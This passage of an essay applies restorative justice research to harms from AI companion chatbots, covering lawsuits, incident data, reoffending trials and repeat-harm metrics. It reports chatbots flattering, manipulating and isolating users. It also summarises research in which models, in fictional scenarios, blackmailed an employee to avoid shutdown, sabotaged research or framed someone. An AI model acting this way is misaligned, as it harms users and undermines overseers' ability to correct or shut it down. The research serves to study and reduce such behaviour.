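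Even a provider that has the logs may not be able to explain everything. The complaint emphasizes the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, but Brooks's conversation about pi began about a week after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The memory feature may have contributed, or the older model may have been flattering enough on its own. A provider also has reasons to explain selectively. In a post quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler warned that AI companies will be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". An outsider should therefore be able to check the explanation against the logs.

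### A gap in responsibility?

A provider could accept all this and still deny that it is to blame. Nobody at OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should convince a recruiter he had broken encryption. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what they can foresee and control. The makers of a learning machine can't fully predict or control what it does, and the machine can't sensibly be blamed either, so there may be nobody to hold responsible. Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought it would be unfair to hold the programmer, the commanding officer or the weapon itself responsible for a war crime the weapon committed.

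The usual reply is that a company can know its product is unpredictable. If it releases a chatbot to millions of people knowing that some of its messages will be harmful, it has chosen to take that risk and can answer for that choice, even if it could not have predicted a particular message. Knox and colleagues define harm in a way that fits this reply, counting a user as harmed if she is worse off than she would have been with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. The comparison with a better design suggests that the provider is responsible, because the user could not have built that design. Among the possible causes of harmful companions, they list short product cycles and training that rewards engagement, which the makers of Xiaoice used explicitly. These causes are hypotheses, but people at the company decide both how long the product cycle is and what the training rewards.

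This reply works less well for a harm that no reasonable company would have anticipated. There may be nobody to blame for such a harm, but someone may still have to answer for it. Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own, and pointed out that people would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. The law often separates responsibility from blame too. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for an injury caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. A provider can likewise explain what happened, compensate the user and correct the problem without admitting to a wrong it did not commit.

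Another philosopher, John Danaher, worries about a "retribution gap". People who have been badly hurt want somebody to punish, and when no individual deserves punishment, they may choose a scapegoat. In a repair process, the scapegoat could easily be the employee the provider sends to the meeting. The facilitator should make clear at the start that this employee is there to answer for the company and did not write the messages.

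### What followed 1,060 AI incidents

Xiao and colleagues still have the best data on what companies and others do after an AI system causes harm. They reviewed by hand all 1,060 complete incident entries that AIAAIC had received before December 2024 and found 671 in which somebody had taken substantial action, such as issuing a refund or redesigning a product. They built their categories from a random 200 of the 671, then checked 20 more and found no new kinds of action.

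GPT-4 Turbo then coded the full set from the summaries and linked news articles, recording which actions had occurred and who took them. Three people also coded a sample of 200 incidents to test the model's coding. They agreed with each other on the actions 93% of the time. The model matched their coding 87% of the time on actions and 79% on who was responsible for them.

| Goal | Share of incidents | Actions counted |
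|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% | Statement by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution | 47% | Investigation (34%), lawsuit (17%) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fine or other penalty (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 28% | Removal or recall (11%), design change (11%), change in law or policy (7%), discontinuation (4%) |

The figures for acknowledgement and remedy both use broad definitions. A statement counts as acknowledgement even if the company denies everything. After a crash involving its driver-assistance system, for example, Tesla released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. Remedy includes fines that go to a government instead of the person harmed. AI companies made statements in 489 incidents and paid compensation in 53.

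Coding errors could distort the counts of the rarest actions most. If GPT-4 Turbo wrongly found compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 cases it recorded would be false. Compensation would then be even rarer than it appears, though counting missed private settlements would raise the figure. The incidents also range from facial recognition to hiring software, so cases involving AI companions could differ.

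The study found almost no incidents in which the people harmed had helped shape the response. Affected users mostly appeared as protesters or plaintiffs. Even when there was compensation, a company or its lawyers usually set the terms. By the standards of restorative justice, this may be the most serious failing, because a generous payment can still leave the harmed person with no say.

### The Character.AI families and the states

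Megan Garcia's lawsuit was among the 1,060 incidents. She sued Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to the company, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, but did not publish the terms. The study ended too early to include the settlement, so its remedy figures will miss some cases that took a long time to resolve.

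Nine months later Character.AI was bankrupt. It had also struggled to earn revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In the United States, a bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with unpaid claims have to join its other creditors. A buyer may acquire the characters and the chat logs without taking on responsibility for past harm. A provider's ability to make amends therefore depends on whether it has money. Lawmakers could require companion companies to carry insurance, and a bankruptcy court could require any buyer to preserve the logs that harmed users may need.

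OpenAI has far more money and faces far more lawsuits. Brooks's case is part of a coordinated proceeding in California, according to his lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project. On 14 October 2026, the same group filed four more suits against OpenAI, and eight states also sued it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the public that ChatGPT was safe. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to build dependence, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida sued in June, so nine state courts may now consider similar claims. British Columbia sued in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

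States have recently had success with such cases. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. Xiao and colleagues found that legal action by regulators was far more likely to have concrete consequences than action by private individuals. But a state sues on behalf of the public and usually keeps the civil penalties, so someone like Micky Small could receive neither money nor an explanation even if OpenAI lost.

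OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". These protections may be good, but they belong under reform, and OpenAI's statement does not acknowledge that ChatGPT harmed anyone. OpenAI is entitled to dispute the states' allegations, which have yet to be proved, but a family hoping for an account of what happened would learn little from its answer.

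### Do lawsuits stop companies admitting fault?

When Milton asked about Brooks's lawsuit, OpenAI called his experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". But in November 2025, in response to the suit by Adam Raine's parents, the company's lawyers argued, among other things, that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Lawyers routinely plead every available defence, but to a bereaved family this one is a refusal to accept responsibility.

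The law gives companies some reason to express sympathy without admitting fault. In California, a plaintiff generally cannot use an expression of sympathy after an accident to prove liability, but can use an admission of fault. The support agent's frank email to Brooks is now a paragraph in the complaint against OpenAI, so the company's lawyers probably don't want support staff to write more emails like it.

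Medicine provides some evidence that admitting errors can cost less than lawyers fear. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. However, the study compared one organisation before and after the change, and malpractice claims may have been falling anyway. An AI provider also faces a different risk, because a surgeon's mistake usually injures one patient, while thousands of other users could cite a provider's admission of a fault in its model.

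One solution would be to protect what people say in a repair meeting without protecting the evidence behind it. California already does this for mediation, where the parties generally cannot use each other's statements in court, but an existing document does not become protected just because someone discussed it. The provider could then speak more openly, and the user would still have her chat logs if the process failed. The provider should also agree in writing to pause any legal deadline for suing. Otherwise, it could gain by letting the process drag on until she can no longer sue.

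Lawsuits can also bring out information that a company would not volunteer. Before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other, and a court can order a reluctant company to hand them over. Besides money, Brooks wants warnings about dependence, an independent monitor to audit OpenAI, and regular publication of its safety tests. If he wins, a court could impose such conditions, which a repair meeting has no power to do.

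### What a settlement can hide

Most lawsuits end before a jury hears the evidence. *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026) reports that YouTube and its parent company Google reached a confidential settlement in June 2026, a month before the trial was due to start in Los Angeles. The case was a bellwether, chosen to indicate how similar cases might turn out. The plaintiff may have got what they needed, but people with similar claims lost a chance to see the evidence against YouTube tested in court.

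A settlement can keep the sum secret, stop the harmed person from speaking, or keep the company's documents from being seen. Keeping the sum secret does little harm to other users and may protect a family from unwanted attention. Losing the documents matters more, because they might show whether the company knew about the problem and which other products shared it. What the families had said before the Character.AI settlements stayed on record. Garcia, for example, had already described her son's death in court papers and to a Senate committee, whereas a user who settles before filing anything leaves no such record.

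A ban on speaking would be especially bad for someone who had already become isolated through an AI companion, because it might stop her from telling a support group what had happened to her. Brooks told Milton that "the whole world should read my entire chat", but another user might be horrified if anyone saw hers. The user should decide how much of her own story stays private, and no agreement should stop her from talking to a clinician or a regulator. The provider should also give the regulator a short description of the fault and the correction, without her name, so that it can't use her privacy to hide the problem from everyone else.

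### Surgical mesh in New Zealand

Surgeons use mesh, a synthetic netting, to support weak tissue when treating conditions such as hernias, pelvic organ prolapse and incontinence. Some patients have suffered chronic pain and other serious complications after receiving it, and many say that doctors did not believe them. In New Zealand, patients campaigned for years before the Ministry of Health agreed to a restorative process, which specialists at Victoria University of Wellington ran in 2019.

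The process began with facilitated circles around the country, where patients and their families told representatives of the health system what had happened. People could also give their accounts privately or online, and more than 600 took part in total. The facilitators then brought patients together with health agencies and professional bodies to agree on what should change. The Ministry published the patients' accounts and the agreed actions in a report, which left a public record that a series of private settlements might not have.

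The university team's evaluation was favourable. Many participants valued being heard and believed, often after years of dismissal, but they also judged the process by whether the agencies then kept their promises. But the evaluators had helped run the process, there was no comparison group, and the results left out people who distrusted the Ministry too much to take part. The evaluation is evidence that such a process is possible on a large scale, but it can't show that patients recovered better than they would have with compensation and an ordinary inquiry.

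Officials with some power over treatment and safety came to listen to people injured by the mesh, and the process did not depend on finding the individual surgeon responsible for each injury. A process for a companion that had harmed many users could work the same way, with people from the provider and a regulator, rather than the AI, listening to users in small groups. It would also need to offer private meetings, because some users would not want to describe a romance with an AI in front of strangers.

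New Zealand had an advantage that most countries lack, because its public accident compensation scheme covers injuries caused by medical treatment and the law in return bars most lawsuits for damages over them. The officials in the circles therefore had less to fear from admitting mistakes than OpenAI would in California. The process also centred on the health system rather than the manufacturers. The provider of an AI companion resembles the manufacturers more than the Ministry, and its attendance would be the hardest to secure.

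The promised changes took time. New Zealand's accident compensation agency agreed to reconsider mesh claims it had rejected, but health officials did not pause the use of mesh for stress incontinence until August 2023, nearly four years after the circles ended. A provider could withdraw a harmful AI character in an afternoon, so a user who had told the provider her story would have little reason to accept such a delay.

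## Whether the harm happens again

A provider can give a harmed user an honest explanation and fair compensation, and its AI companion can still do the same thing to her again, or to somebody else. Researchers have followed human offenders for years to find out whether restorative justice reduces reoffending. Their results are moderately encouraging, but the reasons meeting the victim might change a burglar mostly don't apply to an AI model.

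### Ten trials of conferences

Sherman and colleagues pooled the reoffending results of ten trials, with 1,880 offenders in total. Nine trials counted new convictions over the two years after random assignment, and the tenth, in Indianapolis, counted arrests. They analyzed the results by intention-to-treat.

On average, the conference group reoffended less, by 0.155 of a standard deviation (plausible range 0.06 to 0.25), which is a small effect. If half of a group of offenders would normally commit another crime, an effect of this size would reduce that share to roughly 43%, with a plausible range of 39% to 47%. Nine of the ten trials found less crime after conferences, though only one had a statistically significant result on its own. If conferences made no difference, a pooled result this strong would occur about once in a thousand times.

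| Trials | Number | Average reduction in reoffending, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0.155 |
| Conference added to ordinary justice | 8 | 0.19 |
| Conference in place of prosecution | 2 | 0.001 |
| Violent crime only | 5 | 0.20 |
| Property crime only | 3 | Close to zero |
| Adult offenders | 6 | 0.15 |
| Young offenders | 4 | 0.12 |

There are too few trials to show that any of the differences between these groups is more than chance. The near-zero average for conferences that replaced prosecution comes from only two trials, both in Canberra, with opposite results. The contrast with added conferences is therefore weak evidence for a provider that hopes a restorative meeting might spare it a lawsuit. In Canberra, conferences did better than court for violent offenders under 30, with one of the largest benefits in the review, but somewhat worse for under-18s who had committed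 property crimes. Sherman and colleagues also counted Indianapolis among the eight trials that added a conference, although its conferences replaced other programmes for keeping children out of court.

The most worrying result in the review also came from the Canberra property trial, where repeat offending among Aboriginal offenders rose by more than 200% after conferences, on a before-and-after comparison. The whole trial had only about 250 young people, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. Conferencing draws on Indigenous traditions, but to these teenagers it may have felt like another meeting the police had arranged. Whatever the cause, a programme that helps on average can badly harm one group. Similarly, a change to an AI model might make replies safer in English but do nothing for people who write in another language.

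Sherman and Strang analysed the two Canberra trials themselves, and those trials were less favourable to conferencing on average than the eight that other researchers analysed. This makes it less likely that enthusiasts for conferencing inflated the results.

### Programmes for young offenders

Skinner and colleagues found a similar effect among young people. In the 17 evaluations they analysed by intention-to-treat, the odds ratio for reoffending was 0.79, with a plausible range of 0.68 to 0.91.

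Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If half of the young people would normally reoffend, the odds are 50 to 50, or 1. Multiplying by 0.79 gives odds of 0.79, which is a probability of 0.79 ÷ 1.79, or about 44%. So out of every 100 young people, 44 would reoffend instead of 50, a relative fall of 12%. (Skinner and colleagues describe this as a 12% fall in the odds, but the odds fall by 21%.)

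The reviewers have low confidence in this estimate, as they do in their others. Among young people who reoffended, they found no clear sign that reoffending took longer or that the new offence was less serious than the old one, though only a few studies had measured either. The review includes some of the same British data as the ten trials, so it does not independently confirm them.

It also includes San Francisco's Make-it-Right programme, which had a much larger effect. *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?* (Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog, 2024) studied 143 teenagers aged 13 to 17 whom a prosecutor had already decided to charge with a felony, such as burglary, car theft or assault. Of these, 99 were randomly assigned to the programme and 44 to ordinary prosecution.

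A teenager in the programme had three or four preparatory meetings and wrote a letter of apology, which he read aloud at the conference. The group then agreed on a plan, which might include tutoring, anger management or paying the victim back. Afterwards someone met him every week to check his progress. The programme typically took six months, and the prosecutor filed charges if he dropped out but not if he finished.

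Within six months, police had rearrested 24% of the teenagers assigned to Make-it-Right and 43% of the control group. The gap of 19 percentage points has a wide margin of error, from about 2 to 35 points. After four years the gap was 27 points, but the researchers could follow only the earlier participants for that long. The figures include everyone assigned to the programme, though only 53% completed it.

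The threat of prosecution probably helped to keep the programme group out of trouble at first. But the threat had ended by the end of the first year, and the group still had far fewer arrests over the next three. It is harder to know how much the conference itself contributed, because being spared prosecution and attending the weekly meetings may each have helped. Skinner and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias. The gains also may not last. According to Shem-Tov and colleagues, the Indianapolis programme reduced rearrests in the first year, but the difference later faded.

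In Make-it-Right, the district attorney's office randomly assigned teenagers before anyone asked whether they wanted to take part, so the result covers reluctant teenagers as well as willing ones. This is an advantage over the ten pooled trials. When a victim agreed to the process but did not want to attend, a stand-in took her place, often someone who had experienced a similar crime. A harmed user who could not face meeting a provider could also ask for a stand-in.

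### Violence between partners and relatives

Evidence on domestic violence is closer to the companion cases. The CARA workshops in Hampshire seem to have reduced harm without bringing victims and offenders together. Circles of Peace, the programme Sherman and colleagues left out of their review, does invite the victim to take part. A trained "circle keeper" meets the offender every week, usually with a community volunteer and someone who supports him. The victim can attend all, some or none of the sessions. The group agrees on a written plan for changing his behaviour and checks each week whether he is following it.

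Mills, Barocas and Ariel (2013), in *The next generation of court-mandated domestic violence treatment*, randomly assigned 152 cases in Arizona either to Circles of Peace or to a standard group programme for abusers. The Circles of Peace group had fewer rearrests throughout the two-year follow-up, but the differences in domestic violence rearrests were small enough to be due to chance. Many participants dropped out. The researchers concluded that Circles of Peace did no worse than the standard programme and that courts had no reason yet to switch.

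A second trial, in Salt Lake City, tested adding circles to treatment. According to *Restorative Justice for Domestic Violence Offenders*, judges sent 222 offenders to treatment for misdemeanour domestic violence. The standard group attended 18 weekly group sessions, and the other group attended 12 and then six circles. Over two years, the circles group had 53% fewer new arrests.

That figure is adjusted for past offending, because the circles group happened to start with more of it. Without the adjustment, the circles group averaged 0.37 new arrests and the standard group 0.60, or 38% fewer for the circles group. Adjusting is reasonable, but the result is less secure because it depends so much on the adjustment. Accounts of the trial also disagree on whether the 53% refers to domestic violence or to all offences.

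The number of new crimes halved, but the average crime seems to have been about as serious as before. The researchers interpret a 52% fall in severity as a sign that the crimes were also milder. However, they calculated severity by adding up a score for every new crime, so the total would have halved anyway with half as many crimes.

Barocas, Shimizu and Yang (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Restorative Justice Intervention for Domestic Violence Crimes*, presented a further Utah analysis in January 2026, limited to violence between partners. Among 274 offenders, those who had circles after the standard sessions committed 37.8% fewer new offences of all kinds over two years, and their total severity score was lower by about the same percentage. The abstract gives 138 people in each group, which makes 276 rather than 274, so at least one number is wrong. Some of the offenders may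 also have been in the earlier Utah trial, in which case the two results are not independent.

Together these studies make it hard to argue that restorative justice is always too dangerous for domestic violence. They don't show that the benefit came from meeting the victim, because many victims in Salt Lake City did not attend, often after the relationship had ended. The comparison programme was also weak, since earlier research had found little evidence that it reduces violence.

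Arrests could also have fallen even if the violence had not. If a circle persuaded some victims to give their partner another chance, those victims might have become slower to call the police. Someone who has just made up with an AI companion might likewise stop reporting it, so a fall in complaints after a repair process is weak evidence that the companion has improved.

### Why a conference might change someone

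No trial has compared the possible explanations for these results, and several may be right at once.

According to Braithwaite's idea of reintegrative shaming, a boy who leaves a restorative justice conference believing that he is a thief by nature may go on stealing, but if the people there clearly still want him around, he has a reason to live up to their opinion of him. However, research on abusive men suggests that shame can make them defensive and more violent.

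Another explanation is empathy. A burglar may not think about the people he robbed until one of them describes how she has slept since the break-in. People who find it hard to understand or share others' feelings are more likely to offend, so a meeting that makes a victim's feelings vivid might reduce the risk.

The sociologist Randall Collins theorises that shared emotion at an intense gathering strengthens people's commitment to the group's moral rules. Meredith Rossner analysed observations of the Australian conferences and found that the more emotional ones tended to be followed by less reoffending. The emotion may not have caused the difference, since offenders who were already sorry may have made their conferences more emotional. But the correlation fits the larger average effect for violent crime. Sherman and colleagues describe a conference about a robbery that had put a London cab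 driver in hospital for two weeks, at which the offender was in tears for most of two hours. They could not recall anything similar for property crimes in which the victim and offender had never met.

Fair treatment may matter too. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people are more willing to obey the law when they think the authorities have listened to them and treated them with respect, even if they dislike the outcome. A young offender who avoids court also avoids the label of criminal, which can affect how teachers and employers treat him and how he sees himself.

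### What could carry over to an AI

All of these explanations assume that the meeting changes the person who might offend again. A burglar who has sat through a conference remembers it the next time he passes an open window. But a chat with an AI companion normally does not change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. An apology in one chat therefore cannot protect other users, even if the model felt something like shame while making it.

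An apology from the AI can make some difference to the user who receives it, because a contrite message in the conversation makes considerate replies more likely for a while. But the effect can wear off within a few messages, as it did for the young woman on Character.AI whose companion resumed its sexual remarks.

Retraining changes the model's parameters, and the change applies to every user until the provider changes the model again. Training might also give the model something loosely comparable to empathy or moral understanding, because developers can train it on descriptions of how a kind of behaviour hurts people and why it is wrong. Researchers can test whether this works without knowing what, if anything, the model experiences.

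Shame, empathy and fair treatment could also affect the people who work for the provider. An engineer who attends a conference and hears a user describe two months of missed dinners may later argue for a delayed product change, which could reduce repeat harm. Nobody has tested this. Any effect would depend on the engineer's manager, who wasn't in the room and may care more about how long people chat, and it might end when the engineer changed jobs. The written agreement should therefore name the change and a date for it.

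### Do changes to a model last?

Some of the best evidence on whether training removes bad behaviour comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem the company had found in older Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, an AI system working on its own had the chance to advance its goals by doing something plainly wrong. In one, the system learned from emails that an employee was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair, which gave it the chance to blackmail him.

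The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several different ways and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before this training, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
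| Similar scenarios, with answers that explained the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and gets careful advice | About 1% |

Training the AI to copy good behaviour helped much less than training it on the reasons for that behaviour. The result in the last row is more surprising, because those conversations looked nothing like the test. In them, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This training also used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the training in the row above.

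The team then ran a broader automated assessment using situations the training had not covered. The model trained on advice improved there too, but training on scenarios that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on test-like scenarios is risky because it removes the warning sign and may leave the underlying problem.

A provider could easily make this mistake with a companion. Suppose it trained its model on the 41 messages that criticised a woman's friends, paired with kinder replies. The new version might pass all 300 of the outside tester's messages about seeing friends and still send sulky messages when her sister came to stay. The tester should therefore keep some tests secret from the provider and include related situations, such as a new job or an appointment with a therapist.

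In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AI systems acting well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers suspect that models learn how to expect an AI to behave from science fiction, in which AI systems often behave badly. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. The explanation faintly resembles the idea that a teenager labeled a criminal may become one.

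The benefit of the documents also survived a later stage of training, but that stage consisted of exercises that were themselves meant to make the model less harmful. A companion company might later train its model on users' ratings or on how long they stay, which could make it more harmful. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would survive that kind of training. The experiment also tested fictional crimes by an AI agent, and possessiveness in a long romantic chat may respond differently.

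Deleting bad examples from the training material often fails to prevent the behaviour. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older "teacher" model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a study done at Google DeepMind, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that two odd behaviours, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, came largely from the teacher. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these behaviours, while deleting the same prompts did not. A company that trains its AI companion on answers from a possessive model could therefore pass on the possessiveness even after deleting every jealous message it could find.

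Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults out of a model without making it less capable. Each system worked on one fault, such as deception or sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and the improvements held up on a benchmark the AI researchers had not used, in longer test conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each worked for up to eight hours.

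A provider that can measure a fault well now has a decent chance of reducing it. Cost is a poor excuse for not trying, since each training run took about half an hour on a single chip. With AI companions, the difficult part is measuring the fault. Sycophancy has public benchmarks, but a benchmark for whether a companion gradually turns a user against her friends would have to cover weeks of messages.

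Knowing what caused the behaviour also helps. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team for studying the inner workings of models now spends much of its time tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, partly because a model's written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to why it acted. The team is also still studying how the effects of training spread from one situation to another. If Anthropic is still working this out for its own models, a small AI companion company that rents its model will rarely be sure that it has removed a cause.

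### Testing again after every update

A fix can pass every test and still disappear when the provider replaces the model a few months later. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, for example, began with an update. Providers should therefore repeat the tests for past harms whenever they change the model, its instructions or its memory, as software companies do for old bugs.

The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues would be worth repeating because it is simple and has a published baseline for each app. In 2025, 53 of Character.AI's 200 replies to a goodbye were manipulative, or 26.5%. If a later test found 40 out of 200, or 20%, the company might announce that manipulation had fallen by a quarter. But even if nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. With 1,000 goodbyes in each test, chance would be very unlikely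 to produce the same gap. Because a language model plays the user, running 1,000 would not be much harder than running 200.

The second test should also use the same characters and judge replies the same way. If a company removed its most possessive characters between the tests, the rate would fall without any change to the model. That would still benefit users, but the company should say that this is why the rate fell.

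### A repeat-harm rate for AI companions

Criminologists can ask whether a particular burglar committed another burglary within two years. For a model that talks to millions of people, the answer to the equivalent question is almost always yes, which tells nobody much. A rate is more useful:

**Repeat-harm rate = conversations containing the harm after the change ÷ all conversations in which it could have happened**

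The provider compares this rate with the rate before the change. The definition of the harm must be specific, such as "a reply that criticises the user's friends or objects to her seeing them", and everyone should agree on it before the change. Otherwise the provider could later narrow it to exclude harmful replies that still occur.

Dividing the number of harmful replies by the number of conversations matters because people may use a companion less after a bad experience. If use fell by half, harmful replies would probably fall by half too, even if the companion were no safer. The London burglary and robbery trials had a related problem. They included any offender who had been out of prison for even one day of the two years, and did not adjust for how long each had been free to commit a crime.

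The rate of repeat harm should cover everyone the change was meant to protect, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. If a tenth of users are still on an old version of the app, their conversations count too.

Users who leave are harder to account for. If the users whom a companion harms most easily have all quit, the rate of harm will fall because the remaining users are less vulnerable. A provider can avoid this problem by giving the same saved conversations, with the users' permission, to the old model and the new one and comparing the replies. Criminologists can't do the same, because no teenager can go through both a conference and a prosecution for the same offence, so their trials need a control group. The provider's comparison covers only the next reply, since a real user might have responded differently to the new model and changed the course of the conversation, but it ensures that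 both versions face the same people.

A single rate counts all harms of one kind equally. Sherman and colleagues object to this in criminal justice, where a simple count gives a murder the same weight as a car theft. In the London trials, conferences reduced reconvictions by only 8% for robbery and 16% for burglary. But when researchers estimated each crime's cost to society, they found that the conferences prevented £3.70 of harm for every £1 spent. Across the British sites, the figure ranged from £3.70 to £8.10. There is no agreed monetary value for harms such as being told that your friends despise you, but providers could at least report the gravest harms, such as encouraging suicide, separately from the rest.

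The provider also needs to know what share of previously harmed users experience the same kind of harm again within, say, 90 days. This measure tracks the people harmed, whereas reoffending studies track the offender. It would have counted Micky Small's trip to the bookshop, which would have barely changed an average over hundreds of millions of users.

### What a 12% fall would mean at scale

Suppose a provider handles ten million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 contains a reply urging the user to cut off her friends. That makes 1,000 such replies a day. If a change to the model reduced them by 12%, the same relative reduction as in the youth programmes, 880 a day would remain, or about 321,000 a year.

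Applying the odds ratio of 0.79 directly would leave 790 a day, a fall of 21% instead of 12%, because the odds and probability of something this rare are almost identical. Neither figure is a forecast, because data on teenage offenders can't predict how well a change to a model will work.

A youth court would be right to welcome a 12% fall, because it cannot change a teenager's character, and locking him up to prevent the remaining crimes would do him serious harm. A provider should aim for a larger reduction, because it can keep altering the model, restrict the feature or withdraw it. Even a 99% reduction would leave ten bad replies a day, or 3,650 a year, so the provider would still need a way to find and help the people who received them.

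A few users may also get many of the bad replies. A thousand bad replies a day could mean a thousand people who each get one, or fifty people who each get twenty. Some concentration is likely, as in the donated chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied. A change could improve the average by helping the many users who get one bad reply, without helping the few who get many. This should show up in the figure for previously harmed users.

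Finding such rare replies is difficult. If a provider's software caught 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, each day it would correctly flag 900 conversations and wrongly flag almost 100,000. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would contain the harm, so a repeat-harm rate based on the number of flags would mostly measure the software's mistakes. People have to read a random sample of the flagged conversations to estimate how many are real, and a smaller sample of the unflagged ones to see what the software misses.

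Small improvements are also hard to confirm. Even with perfect detection, a provider would need about ten million conversations before the change and ten million after it to have a good chance of distinguishing a 12% fall from luck. A 90% fall would require only a little over 100,000 each time. A large companion company could collect either number, but an outside auditor with a few thousand test conversations could not reliably detect a harm this rare. The auditor would have to use conversations chosen to provoke the harm, which can show whether one version is safer than another but not how often the harm occurs in ordinary use.

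Human reoffending figures also change slowly, because each offender decides separately, but a single update can change the behaviour of every companion on a platform at once. If an update raised the rate in this example from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the companions would give 10,000 bad replies on the first full day, and a provider that published its repeat-harm rate once a year might not notice for months.
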